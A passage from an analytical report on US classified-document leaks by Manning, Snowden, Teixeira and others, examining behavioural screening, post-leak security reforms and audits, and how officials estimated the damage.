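A second screen with the same accuracy, applied only to the people already flagged, would improve the odds. It would leave about 8 leakers and 100 innocent people, so about 1 in 13 of those still flagged would be a leaker. This assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both respond to, say, a bad relationship with a manager. Screening a smaller group also helps. If all 10 leakers were among 20,000 people with privileged access, the first screen alone would flag 9 leakers and about 200 others. But Manning was an ordinary user, so a programme limited to administrators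 would not have screened her.

### Do behavioural indicators predict leaking?

The assumed false-flag rate of 1 per cent is probably too low for a screen based on personality. After Manning's arrest, the government used her case to build a profile of a likely leaker and told staff to watch their colleagues for traits including "greed", "ego" and "disgruntlement", according to a 31-page document that Manning obtained, which is described in Common Dreams' *Chelsea Manning* (2016). Manning called the programme reprehensible.

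Disgruntlement fits both Manning and Snowden, but it also fits a large number of other employees. If one employee in ten showed it, the screen in the example would flag 100,000 innocent people instead of 10,000, and a flagged person would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being a leaker. A profile drawn from known leakers can at best show how common a trait is among leakers. The false-flag rate depends entirely on how common the trait is among everyone else, which the profile doesn't measure. Greed doesn't fit even Manning, whose case is behind the profile, since prosecutors never accused her of leaking for money.

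To test such indicators properly, researchers would have to record them in advance for a large workforce and wait to see who leaked. At the example's rate of one bulk leaker per 100,000 people, a study of 10,000 would probably include none. Researchers can instead study more common misconduct, such as minor security violations, but an indicator that predicts who will lose a badge may not predict who will copy a database.

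A person wrongly flagged may lose access to classified systems and be unable to work during the inquiry. Colleagues may also become suspicious because of the absence. Other staff then learn to hide whatever gets people flagged. Manning was already afraid to be open with the mental health service, and a programme that treated distress as a sign of disloyalty would have given her another reason to avoid it.

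The warning signs still deserved a response. A flagged person is unlikely to be a leaker and should not be treated as a suspect, but a quick check is reasonable, such as a telephone call to a former employer or a second look at the clearance database. Some of the signs also called for action whatever they implied about leaking. A soldier who goes for a weapons rack during a conversation about lateness needs help and should not be at work that night.

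Behavior closely tied to the leak is more informative than temperament, because fewer innocent people show it. Far more people have a bad temper than search for WikiLeaks over 100 times from a classified laptop, or have a network drive far fuller than anyone else's. In Hawaii, the clearest sign was probably Snowden's request to use a colleague's certificate, which the colleague admitted only after the first stories had come out.

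## What did the US government change, and did it work?

After Manning's leak, the government blocked the copying method she had used, then ordered every agency with classified networks to set up a programme to detect insider threats. Agencies were still setting up these programmes when Snowden started copying documents. His leak led to a second round of reforms, mostly at the NSA. The reforms have probably made it harder to copy documents in bulk onto a disc or drive, but in the best-known leaks since then, officials learned of the loss from outside events rather than their own monitoring.

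### Blocking the disc burners

On 12 August 2010, less than three weeks after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports, the Secretary of Defense ordered two internal studies. Takai and Ferguson gave the Senate the results the following March. The studies found that deployed units relied too much on removable media and that the Defense Department had little ability to spot unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

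The quickest remedy was to stop most SIPRNet computers from writing to discs and removable drives. The Defense Department did this with the Host Based Security System, a program it was already installing on its workstations. About 12 per cent of the machines still needed to write, and on those the program reported every write to a central monitor in real time. It also reported attempts by people without permission. Where the program was not yet running, technicians removed the disc-burning software or the drive itself.

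Under these rules Manning would probably have had to burn her discs on a shared machine, and each disc would have left a record that somebody could have read the same day. The department completed most of the change within about six months. Later reforms took far longer, probably because they required people to judge their colleagues' behaviour, while this one mainly required changing settings.

The department also planned to give smart cards to SIPRNet's 400,000 to 500,000 military users by the end of 2012, and to make every web server on the network require one by mid-2013. A server could then identify each person who requested a document, which the cable database had never done. The cards only proved identity, so officials still had to decide which documents each person needed.

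### A rule for every agency

In October 2011 President Obama extended the effort to the whole executive branch with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). Each agency with access to classified networks had to name a senior official to oversee the sharing and safeguarding of information, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, assess its own compliance every year, and allow outside assessments. The order covered contractors as well as employees and exempted lawful whistleblowing.

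The order created an interagency Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The task force had a year to write minimum standards binding on every agency, and would later check whether agencies' programmes were adequate. A separate steering committee of senior officials was in overall charge. The order provided no money, and agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

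The order also made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical standards to protect classified networks. The NSA was therefore helping to set security rules for the rest of the government in the months before Snowden began copying its files.

Obama issued the policy and the minimum standards in November 2012, according to ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That was a few weeks after the one-year deadline. The *National Insider Threat Policy* and its standards required each agency to:

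- appoint a senior official to run the programme and report on it to the agency's head every year;
- give a central team access to security, personnel and computer records, including print logs and records of unauthorised use of removable media;
- have the technical capability for user activity monitoring, the recording and analysis of what people do on a network in order to spot misuse, on all classified networks;
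- have cleared staff sign an agreement accepting the monitoring, and display a warning on the network;
- train cleared staff to recognise and report insider threats, within 30 days of their starting and then every year.

The central team was the most useful idea in the standards for cases like Manning's and Snowden's. In both cases, the warning signs were scattered. Manning's sergeant knew about the overturned table, while the logs of her searches for WikiLeaks were stored on a server. An NSA administrator had seen Snowden's full drive, and the CIA had a file on his conduct. Combining such information could justify an inquiry even if no single piece would.

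The monitoring standard was weaker than it looked, because it required a capability but barely specified how well it had to work. *Insider Threats* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department. All six had begun programmes that incorporated the minimum standards, but only three had developed the baseline of normal activity that monitoring software needs.

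### Why the rules did not reach Snowden

The limits on removable media applied to SIPRNet, but Snowden copied from NSANet and JWICS. The government-wide standards did apply to the NSA, but they came too late, because Snowden had already been downloading in bulk for four months when Obama issued them.

Agencies then had 180 days to start their programmes. A 2015 audit quoted in Greenewald's *Audit of the National Reconnaissance Office Insider Threat Program* (2017) gives the deadline as 20 May 2013, the day after Snowden left Hawaii. Agencies only had to name the senior official, issue a policy and submit a plan by then, so they could have met the deadline without monitoring anyone.

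The monitoring software was late too. In December 2010 the White House had set up an earlier task force on access to classified information, and one of its projects was a system to detect unusual behaviour on all the intelligence agencies' classified computers. The NSA chose a Raytheon product. iTnews' *NSA's anti-leak upgrade hobbled by bandwidth issue*, a Reuters report from October 2013, quoted officials who said the agency had not installed the latest version in Hawaii before Snowden joined Booz Allen because the site's network connection was too slow to run it properly.

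The NSA would not discuss its schedule for Hawaii. A spokeswoman said that Snowden's disclosures had "naturally compelled" the agency to speed up its plans.

The missing software might have made little difference, because even a newer program, like the NSA's existing traffic alerts, would have struggled to tell Snowden's copying from his work. Reuters was also describing the site he joined in spring 2013, after he had already spent months copying from the old building nearby.

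The training might have helped more. After a course on reporting suspicious requests, the colleague who lent Snowden his certificate might have refused, or told the security office about the request. But the course might equally have made no difference, since the colleague already knew that the NSA had denied Snowden the access.

Agencies kept missing their deadlines after Snowden's leak. Congress had wanted detection systems running by 1 October 2013, but agencies reported that they were far from ready, and Congress moved the date for full operation back a year (Security Magazine, 2013). The Department of Defense Inspector General (2015) found that the military services still did not fully meet the minimum standards, partly because the department had given them neither guidance nor consistent resources. The department issued fuller guidance in July 2019, as GAO had recommended.

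The Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was slower still. According to Defense One (2023), GAO reported in 2023 that the department had not put seven required measures in place nine years after starting its programme, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from reviewers. One continuing concern was whether the department monitored users on all its classified networks.

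### Secure the Net

In June 2013 the NSA began a campaign called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 initiatives for tightening controls on its computers and data and increasing oversight of its staff. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, Congress had meanwhile told the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators and told the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce the number of such administrators across the intelligence agencies. Congress also wanted Scattered Castles, the clearance database that the NSA had checked too early in Snowden's case, to show warnings as close to real time as possible.

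Congress also asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited. The auditors picked seven initiatives they considered high-risk, all concerning privileged access. Between January and July 2016, they visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

| Initiative | Auditors' verdict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
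| New model for system administration | Effective | The NSA had sorted administrators into tiers with different levels of access |
| Count the administrators | Effective | It had identified them and removed rights from some who did not need them |
| Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk administrators did not have to use it |
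| Technology to watch privileged users | Not effective | It did not cover all of them |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose after re-enrolment |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose for a year |

The NSA declared its initiative to reduce the number of privileged users complete without reducing the number. It had no reliable count from before the leak. Between July and September 2013, it revoked some of these users' privileges and made them apply by email to get them back. It recorded the initiative as complete in July, before this process had ended. The auditors said the new count should have been the starting point for cuts, but the NSA presented it as the cut itself. The number then rose steadily. The figures are redacted in the released audit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase was large.

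The NSA handled data transfer agents in much the same way. In January 2014 it replaced its corrupted list by making everyone reapply. The number of applications was lower than an earlier estimate, which the NSA could not support, and it declared the initiative complete on that basis. A deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim had been to identify and vet the agents, not to reduce their number.

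That explanation has some merit, because a longer list of people the agency has checked may well be safer than a shorter list that nobody can produce. But the initiative was called "Reduce the Number of Authorized DTAs", so a member of Congress who read that it was complete would have assumed the number had gone down.

The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The same deputy told them repeatedly that the NSA had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks. The agency asked them to soften the sentence reporting this with words such as "tactical" or "reactionary". The auditors agreed that those words were fair but left the sentence unchanged.

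The NSA accepted all the audit's recommendations, although the auditors thought several of its answers were incomplete. In its formal reply, the agency called its progress "a good news story". Gregory Smithberger, its chief information officer, wrote that there were "no silver bullets" in network security and that several layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. After the audit was declassified, the NSA told FCW, for *Watchdog*, that it had "never stopped seeking" ways to strengthen its controls.

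The audit is good evidence that the NSA's reports of completion were unreliable, because the auditors asked for the underlying records and inspected the racks. It is weaker evidence about the campaign as a whole. The auditors chose seven initiatives because they looked risky, so three failures out of seven do not imply that 17 of the 40 failed. They also did not visit Hawaii. They examined two-person control of entry to server rooms, but the House committee had thought that two-person control of transfers to removable media would have hampered Snowden, and the declassified audit does not show whether that rule was working.

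According to the committee, four of the initiatives were still unfinished in August 2016. Congress had by then told the NSA to plan to finish its improvements by the end of 2018. The CIA was also behind. Its inspector general reported in August 2016 that ordinary and privileged users could still log in to its main systems without a second proof of identity, such as a physical token.

On 27 August 2016, two days before the auditors published their report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, who had worked at the NSA for Booz Allen. He had been taking classified material home for about 20 years, and agents seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. A judge sentenced him to nine years in 2019. Prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything on, so his case was not a leak, but neither the old controls nor the new ones had stopped him from taking the material. Also in August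 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established whether an insider was the source.

### Continuous vetting

The reforms also included continuous vetting, which replaces the periodic reinvestigation of clearance holders with ongoing automated checks. The House committee argued in 2014 that such checks might have prevented Snowden's leak. It listed records the checks could use, including foreign travel, foreign contacts, credit databases and criminal records.

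The Federation of American Scientists replied that the committee had not explained how any of these records would have exposed Snowden. If he was neither a spy nor short of money, none of them would have helped. This objection is convincing for the listed records. The case is stronger for a different reform, the automatic sharing of unfavourable information between agencies, which would have alerted the NSA to the CIA's entry about Snowden in 2009.

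In Manning's case, continuous vetting would have depended on her sergeant reporting incidents such as her overturning a table. Automated checks would not have found an incident like that in credit reports or police databases.

By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the checks, and its difficulty in 2026 is handling the alerts they produce. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how the agency handles alerts on their employees and want figures on the outcomes. In September the agency was still gathering information on how alerts are managed and resolved.

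Almost every alert will be about someone who would never leak. Nobody outside the agency can judge whether the system justifies the burden on the people it flags without knowing how many alerts lead to a real concern and how long those people wait for an answer.

Officials are also trying to make the checks faster. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), one official says the agency wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the matter to a human. In August, Pedersen (2026) wrote in *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct* that new rules may give agencies another way to act on misconduct that vetting uncovers, but he doubted that agencies would automatically be ready to use it. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in July GAO was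 still pressing the Director of National Intelligence to act on GAO's priority recommendations about vetting. Faster checks will produce alerts sooner, but they will not help if the alerts then go unreviewed for long periods.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, an airman first class, maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Like Snowden, he had access to JWICS to keep the systems running. The FBI believes that he began posting classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, in February 2022. At first he typed out passages. Around January 2023, worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, he began taking documents home, including some about the war in Ukraine, and photographing them. The photographs spread to larger sites, newspapers reported on them in early April, and the FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023.

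By then the minimum standards were more than ten years old, so the case is a fair test of them. The fullest account of how his unit applied them is the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), which describes four occasions when colleagues noticed him seeking intelligence that he did not need:

- July or August 2022: someone saw him reading intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
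- 15 September 2022: a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. A supervisor told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it.
- 25 October 2022: at a briefing he asked very detailed questions and offered answers that seemed to come from Top Secret material. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
- 30 January 2023: a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. The squadron gave security officials a much-reduced version of the story, without the memos.

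The inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood that they had to report this behaviour and deliberately did not. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". They wrote memos for the record instead, as Manning's sergeant had done in 2010. The Air Force had a central hub to combine warning signs from different sources, as the standards intended, but nobody reported these signs to it.

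The inspector general estimated that reporting Teixeira could have shortened the leak by several months. It would not have prevented the leak, because he had been posting for about five months before anyone noticed him. A full report in September 2022 would have come about four months before he began photographing documents. The photographs were more damaging than his typed summaries because readers could see that the documents were genuine.

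The technical controls were also weak. On night shifts, Teixeira's three-person crew were often the only people in the building, and one of them could be alone for hours. Their main jobs were to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones. Nothing monitored what they printed, so any of them could have printed large numbers of documents unnoticed. The standards had listed print logs among the records insider threat teams should receive.

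Need-to-know had broken down as it had on SIPRNet. Many in the unit believed that a clearance and an account entitled them to read anything they could find on JWICS. Their leaders had encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings, a practice called "know your why", to help them understand the mission. This made it awkward to tell one of them that he did not need to read intelligence.

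Teixeira's background check turned up some unfavourable information. Officials still granted him a clearance in June 2021 and did not tell his unit what the check had found. The inspector general thought that closer monitoring might have been possible, and that the unit might have acted sooner, if it had known.

The unit held the annual security training that the reforms required, but in group discussions with 199 of its members, 80 per cent called it ineffective. They got it on a single day along with many other mandatory subjects. The unit could still have recorded the training as done in a self-assessment, much as the NSA recorded its initiatives as complete.

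The Air Force began disciplining 15 people in September 2023 and relieved the wing's commander. In its *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*, it promised stricter enforcement of need-to-know and clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, although need-to-know and reporting had both been required for years. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and that November a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

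The case also offers some evidence that the reforms helped. Teixeira maintained computers on a Top Secret network and had plenty of time alone, yet he took documents out on paper, a few at a time. Limits on removable media may have pushed him to this slower method. Alternatively, he may not have wanted more documents, since he was trying to impress an online group and chose items that would interest them.

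### Other leaks since Snowden

The largest known leak since Snowden's came from the CIA. The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, which began publishing files on its hacking tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, who had worked for both the NSA and the CIA, in June 2018, as SecurityWeek reported. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in February 2024 for this and other crimes. He had copied the files in April 2016, more than three years after the standards required monitoring on all classified networks. An internal CIA task force found in 2017 that the network he used had no such monitoring and no effective limits on removable media.

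In November 2018 the Insider Threat Task Force published a new framework to help agencies go beyond the minimum standards. The publicly known cases since 2024 involve far fewer documents, and several of them involve paper:

- Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed Top Secret documents on Israel's plans to strike Iran, photographed them and sent them to people without clearances. They appeared online in October 2024. The FBI arrested him within four weeks, and he received a sentence of 37 months in June 2025.
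- Nathan Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. The FBI arrested him in May 2025 after a tip that someone had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government. Prosecutors said that he copied classified information onto a notepad by hand and carried the pages out of the building.
- Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor in Maryland with a Top Secret clearance, was the target of an FBI arrest in January 2026. Prosecutors accused him of taking intelligence reports home and passing information to a reporter.

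Laatsch's job would have taught him what the monitoring looked for, and a paper notepad leaves no computer record of the copying. The FBI's speed with Rahman suggests that agencies have become better at tracing leaks after they happen, since an agency with good print logs can list everyone who printed a leaked page.

The table compares how officials learned of five leaks and how long this took from the first known copying or posting.

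| Insider | What alerted officials | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Manning | Lamo's tip | 5 months |
| Snowden | First news story and his absence from work | 11 months |
| Schulte | WikiLeaks' announcement | 11 months |
| Teixeira | Documents spreading online | 14 months |
| Rahman | Documents appearing online | 6 months |

### Counting the leaks that did not happen

Monitoring did not raise the first alarm in any of these five cases. This counts against the claim that the reforms detect leakers in time, but the cases are a biased sample. If monitoring catches someone on the first day, the agency can withdraw their access before anything leaks, and the public may never hear of it. Agencies have published no reliable count of such cases. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because someone caught with ten files might have been planning a leak or just working at home against the rules.

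Deterrence is harder still to measure, since nobody records a decision not to leak. Public statistics help only a little. Suppose bulk leaks averaged one every three years before the reforms, which then halved the rate. Ten years would bring an expected 3.3 leaks at the old rate and 1.7 at the new one. If leaks occur independently, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^−3.3, about 4 per cent, at the old rate and e^−1.7, about 19 per cent, at the new. Ten years without a leak would therefore be evidence for the reforms, because that outcome is roughly five times as likely at the new rate as at the old.

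No insider is publicly known to have leaked classified American documents in bulk since Schulte copied the CIA's files in 2016, which fits the hopeful view. But the old rate in the example is a guess based on very few events, and other things also changed over the decade. Courts handed down long sentences, and WikiLeaks, which had published both Manning's and Schulte's files, became much less active after British police arrested Assange in 2019. Martin's hoard also shows that an insider can copy material for years without publishing any of it, as a spy would have good reason to do.

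Agencies could learn more by testing the controls directly. A trusted employee could try to copy a large set of harmless files marked as secret, with only a few senior people aware of the test, and the agency could measure how much the employee copied and how long it took anyone to respond. Repeating the test at different sites would give failure rates within months. The results would show whether the technical controls work against known methods, but not whether a supervisor would report a colleague.

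The case is strongest for blocking removable media, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention and because recent leakers have mostly taken paper documents. The case for monitoring is weaker. It has made leakers easier to identify afterwards, but there is little public evidence that it prevents leaks. The duty to report colleagues failed in Teixeira's unit for much the same reason as in Manning's, because the people who saw the warning signs had to decide whether to make trouble for someone they worked with.

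## How is the damage from a bulk leak measured?

A damage assessment is an official study of what a leak exposed and what harm followed or could follow. Its authors first have to decide which documents to count. A bulk leak involves five sets:

1. documents the insider could reach
2. documents the insider opened
3. documents the insider copied
4. documents the insider handed to somebody else
5. documents that somebody published

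Each set on the list is usually smaller than the one before it, but a bulk-download tool can copy files that no person has opened. American officials therefore talk about files that Snowden "touched", meaning files that he or his software accessed.

Manning sent WikiLeaks nearly everything she copied, and WikiLeaks published most of it, so there has been little argument about the numbers. In Snowden's case, the official count of copied documents is about a thousand times the number published.

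### The 1.5 million documents

General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until March 2014, admitted soon afterwards that the agency could not count what Snowden took. In an interview quoted by The Intercept (2014), he said it could count only the documents Snowden had touched and "may have downloaded", which numbered more than a million. The NSA probably could not tell which of these he took because the workstation he used to remove files helped him avoid the agency's auditing.

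Early news reports put the Snowden figure at 1.7 million files. VICE News' *Inside Washington's Quest to Bring Down Edward Snowden* traced that number to unclassified talking points that the Defense Department sent to Congress on 8 January 2014. By June, officials had reconstructed which files were on the networks at the time and reduced their estimate from 1.77 million to about 1.5 million. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, explained that "a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down" (Lawrence Journal-World's *Snowden's impact being reassessed*).

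In emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017), Marcy Wheeler adds the 374,000 blank documents that the official count leaves out, for a total of almost 1.9 million. She argues that Snowden must have downloaded many things he never meant to leak, since no one would intend to leak blank documents. The blank documents are good evidence that his tools collected indiscriminately, but they do not show what he did with the other 1.5 million.

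Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, rejected the official count of 1.5 million as "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016), arguing that it reflected what Snowden may have had access to. Charlie Savage, a reporter who worked with some of the leaked files, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the 1.5 million were essentially the files indexed by a search program that Snowden ran across NSA servers. If so, the figure is a count of the files he touched, although the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence presents it as a count of the files he removed.

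Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer than 1.5 million documents and had left "a trail of digital bread crumbs" so that the NSA could tell which files he had only touched. This account comes from a book critical of him, reproduced on the site Epstein Exposed. The book adds that the NSA apparently missed the trail, but no public evidence confirms that the trail existed. The 1.5 million figure is best treated as an upper limit on the number of useful documents he copied.

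There is less disagreement about how many documents Snowden handed over. Alexander estimated between 50,000 and 200,000, according to iTnews' *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*. The low end is close to the size of the archive Snowden unlocked for Poitras and Gellman, which held about 50,000 documents.

| Set | Estimate for Snowden | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Could reach | No public figure | – |
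| Touched | More than 1 million; about 1.5 million in Savage's account | Up to 100% |
| Copied | About 1.5 million, or nearly 1.9 million with blanks | 100% without blanks |
| Handed over | 50,000 to 200,000 | 3% to 13% |
| Published by June 2014 | About 300 | 0.02% |
| Published or referenced by August 2016 | Fewer than 1,500 | Less than 0.1% |

Politicians often described one set of documents, such as those leaked, using facts about another, such as those taken. Devin Nunes, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told NPR that most of what was leaked concerned defence. When the reporter asked how he could know, Nunes said the committee knew what was taken, "not necessarily what was leaked" (Welna 2016, *House Intelligence Committee Reviews Classified Report On Edward Snowden*).

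Nunes may have been right about the documents Snowden copied. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which led the Pentagon's assessment, counted more than 900,000 Defense Department files among them. But VICE News could not identify any story from the first two years that drew on those files. Most of the copied documents could therefore have had nothing to do with privacy, even if most of the published ones concerned surveillance.

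Snowden denied that he was after military information. When members of Congress asked why he had so many military files, DIA briefers partly defended him by saying that he appeared to have taken everything he could reach.

### Two ways of assessing the same leak

The Defense Department learned on 10 July 2013 that Snowden had taken documents containing its information. The next day Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), set up Information Review Task Force-2, whose core staff had assessed the WikiLeaks releases in 2010. On a typical day, between 200 and 250 people worked on the review. They began with Defense Department material that did not come from the NSA, according to the DIA's redacted assessment (2013), and the department eventually reviewed all 1.5 million documents.

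The intelligence agencies took a narrower approach. Their National Counterintelligence and Security Center sorted the documents into three tiers:

- **Tier One:** documents that the media had published in whole or in part.
- **Tier Two:** unpublished documents that, judging by the forensic evidence, Snowden would have collected along with those in Tier One. The agencies believed that the media had them.
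- **Tier Three:** the remaining documents he had accessed, whose whereabouts were unknown.

In May 2016 the agencies were still assessing Tier One and did not plan to assess the other two tiers, which worried the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. The committee also complained that the assessment, unlike earlier ones, did not cover Snowden's motives or whether he was a foreign agent.

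The methods differ because they serve different purposes. A commander who relies on a secret technique needs to know whether an enemy might have read about it, since waiting for proof could mean losing a battle. Flynn told Congress that his agency had to assume Snowden took every document he accessed (AP's *US official*). An intelligence agency assessing what it has already lost can start with the published documents, because it knows its targets could read them and can watch how those targets respond.

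Wheeler offers another explanation for the agencies' choice. She thinks they had probably spent years listening for signs that foreign governments had the unpublished documents and had found none. This is plausible, but agencies with too few analysts might also have put Tier One first, and the public version of the committee's review does not show which explanation is right.

By June 2016 the Defense Department's review had identified 13 high-risk issues. The House committee reported that eight of them concerned the department's own capabilities and would put American troops at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information. This finding describes potential harm and doesn't establish that any had occurred.

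Clapper made a similar qualification in early 2014. He first called the leak the most massive and damaging theft of intelligence in American history. A week later, after some historians questioned the comparison with the Soviet spies who stole atomic bomb designs, he called it "potentially" the most damaging, AP reported.

The cost figures also rest partly on assumptions. The committee said the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to mitigate the damage and would eventually spend billions. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Congress in 2014 that he suspected the cost could reach billions. But the committee acknowledged that no one had estimated the total cost across the intelligence agencies. A 2015 study covered only two years of spending by the NSA and the CIA, and its result is redacted.

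Money spent on mitigation is a real loss even if nobody hostile ever read the documents. If the Army replaced a radio system because Snowden may have copied its manual, it would pay the same amount whether the manual reached Moscow or he deleted it unread. A large mitigation bill is therefore weak evidence that an enemy obtained anything, since the bill and the warning of damage both rest on the same worst-case assumption.

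The people asking for these figures also had reasons to want large ones. VICE News obtained DIA papers in which members of both parties pressed for material to use publicly against Snowden. Two senior members of the House committee said the number of military files was important for "changing the narrative". Wheeler adds that Congress was looking for money for the Pentagon's response at the same time. These motives are a reason to be careful with unexplained totals, though they don't make the estimates false.

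### Did Russia or China get the files?

The worst-case damage depends largely on whether a foreign government obtained unpublished documents. Time reported that Snowden said there was "a zero percent chance" that Russia or China had received any, because he had given everything to journalists in Hong Kong and kept no copies. According to Savage, a Hong Kong lawyer who represented Snowden said he had seen Snowden destroy his hard drives.

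The evidence that Snowden shared intelligence with Russia is weaker than it first appears. The House committee said that a Russian legislator, Frants Klintsevich, had "publicly conceded" that Snowden did so. *During Tenure In Russia, Edward Snowden Has Kept A Low Profile* (Kelly, 2016) gives the rest of Klintsevich's answer, that security services will get information if they can. That sounds more like a general view of how spies behave than knowledge of what Snowden did. Wizner told Kelly that the Russians had approached Snowden and that he had refused to cooperate.

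The committee also stated that Snowden "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services" (House Intelligence Committee). The evidence for this is classified. The approach Wizner described would count as contact, so the statement could be true even if Snowden handed nothing over.

Edward Jay Epstein's book *How America Lost Its Secrets* relies on a September 2013 interview in which the interviewer asked Snowden's Russian lawyer whether Snowden had material that was not yet public. The lawyer replied, "Certainly." Savage points out that they had been discussing files the journalists already had, so the lawyer may have meant those. Chris Inglis, the NSA's deputy director until 2014, later said he saw no evidence that Snowden had worked for Russia or China.

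Foreign spies could have obtained the files without Snowden's cooperation. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had handled some of them, thought the journalists' precautions were almost certainly not enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. In *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents* (Schneier, 2015), he also argued that Russia and China had probably broken into the NSA's networks and read the documents before Snowden took them. He offered no direct proof but cited similar break-ins, including a Russian one at the White House.

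If Schneier is right, Snowden did much less damage with respect to those two countries, because a leak harms a government only if its rivals learn something new from it. Public evidence does not prove that Snowden gave Russia his archive. It is harder to rule out that Russia got into the archive through somebody else's computer. Snowden could also have passed on what he remembered, even if the hard drives were destroyed.

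### What officials found after Manning's leak

Within two days of the Afghan reports appearing in July 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Brigadier General Robert Carr to set up the first Information Review Task Force. More than 20 agencies took part, reviewing more than 740,000 pages line by line. The task force finished a 107-page report in June 2011. BuzzFeed News obtained it through a lawsuit in 2017, with more than half of it blacked out.

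BuzzFeed News summarised the report as showing no real harm to American interests, but the passages it quoted are narrower. The task force was highly confident that the Iraq documents would have "no direct personal impact" on current and former American leaders in Iraq, a finding that did not cover ordinary soldiers or Iraqis. On Afghanistan, the task force expected no "significant impact" on American operations but saw potential for "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population.

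In further pages released in 2019, the task force concluded that the leaks had put the lives of cooperating Afghans, Iraqis and other foreigners "at increased risk", according to BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*. A separate military team studied 111,000 leaked records about improvised bombs and predicted that insurgents would change their tactics and that more local people identified in the records would be intimidated or assassinated.

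In July 2010, Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that WikiLeaks and its source might already have blood on their hands. At Manning's sentencing hearing in the summer of 2013, defence lawyers asked Carr, the prosecution's first witness, about deaths. He said, "I don't have a specific example," Democracy Now! reported.

Carr did try to tell the court about one Afghan, whom the Taliban claimed to have executed after finding him in the war logs. The leaked material did not name the man, according to Courthouse News. Nextgov's *The Government Can't Connect a Single Death to Bradley Manning's Leaks* (2013) reports that the judge, Colonel Lind, excluded the claim as hearsay and struck part of Carr's testimony from the record.

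Some headlines overstated Carr's answer as proof that nobody had died. Techdirt's *US Military Admits No One Died Because Of Manning's Leaks* (2013) reports that the Americans could not find some of the contacts named in the logs, that some had died before the leak, and that others turned out to be insurgents. Nobody can say what happened to the missing contacts. But Carr thought enemies were unlikely to have identified the contacts, because the names did not appear in Arabic.

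He also described harm other than deaths, saying the leak revealed tactics, strained relations with allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating, according to Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial*. A count of deaths doesn't include informants who stop talking, but soldiers may then miss a bomb that an informant would have told them about.

The New York Times reported in January 2011 that the State Department was warning hundreds of activists, foreign officials and businesspeople named in the cables about possible threats, and had moved a handful of them to safer places. Officials at Manning's sentencing hearing spoke of diplomatic sources at risk and strained foreign relations, according to a HuffPost passage quoted by The Brad Blog. One official said that some allies had become "chesty".

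Gates played down the diplomatic harm at a press conference on 30 November 2010, days after the first cables appeared. He called talk of a foreign policy meltdown "fairly significantly overwrought" and said governments deal with the United States because it is in their interest, "not because they trust us". He said the leak was embarrassing and awkward but thought the consequences would be "fairly modest" (U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen from the Pentagon* (2010)).

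Gates recalled that when Congress began serious oversight of intelligence in the 1970s, many people expected foreign services to stop sharing secrets with Washington, and that those fears proved unfounded. But his view is only limited evidence of the damage, because he gave it nine months before WikiLeaks published all the cables without redactions. He was also talking about relations between governments, not about what might happen to activists named in the cables.

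### Why the worst case and the known harm differ

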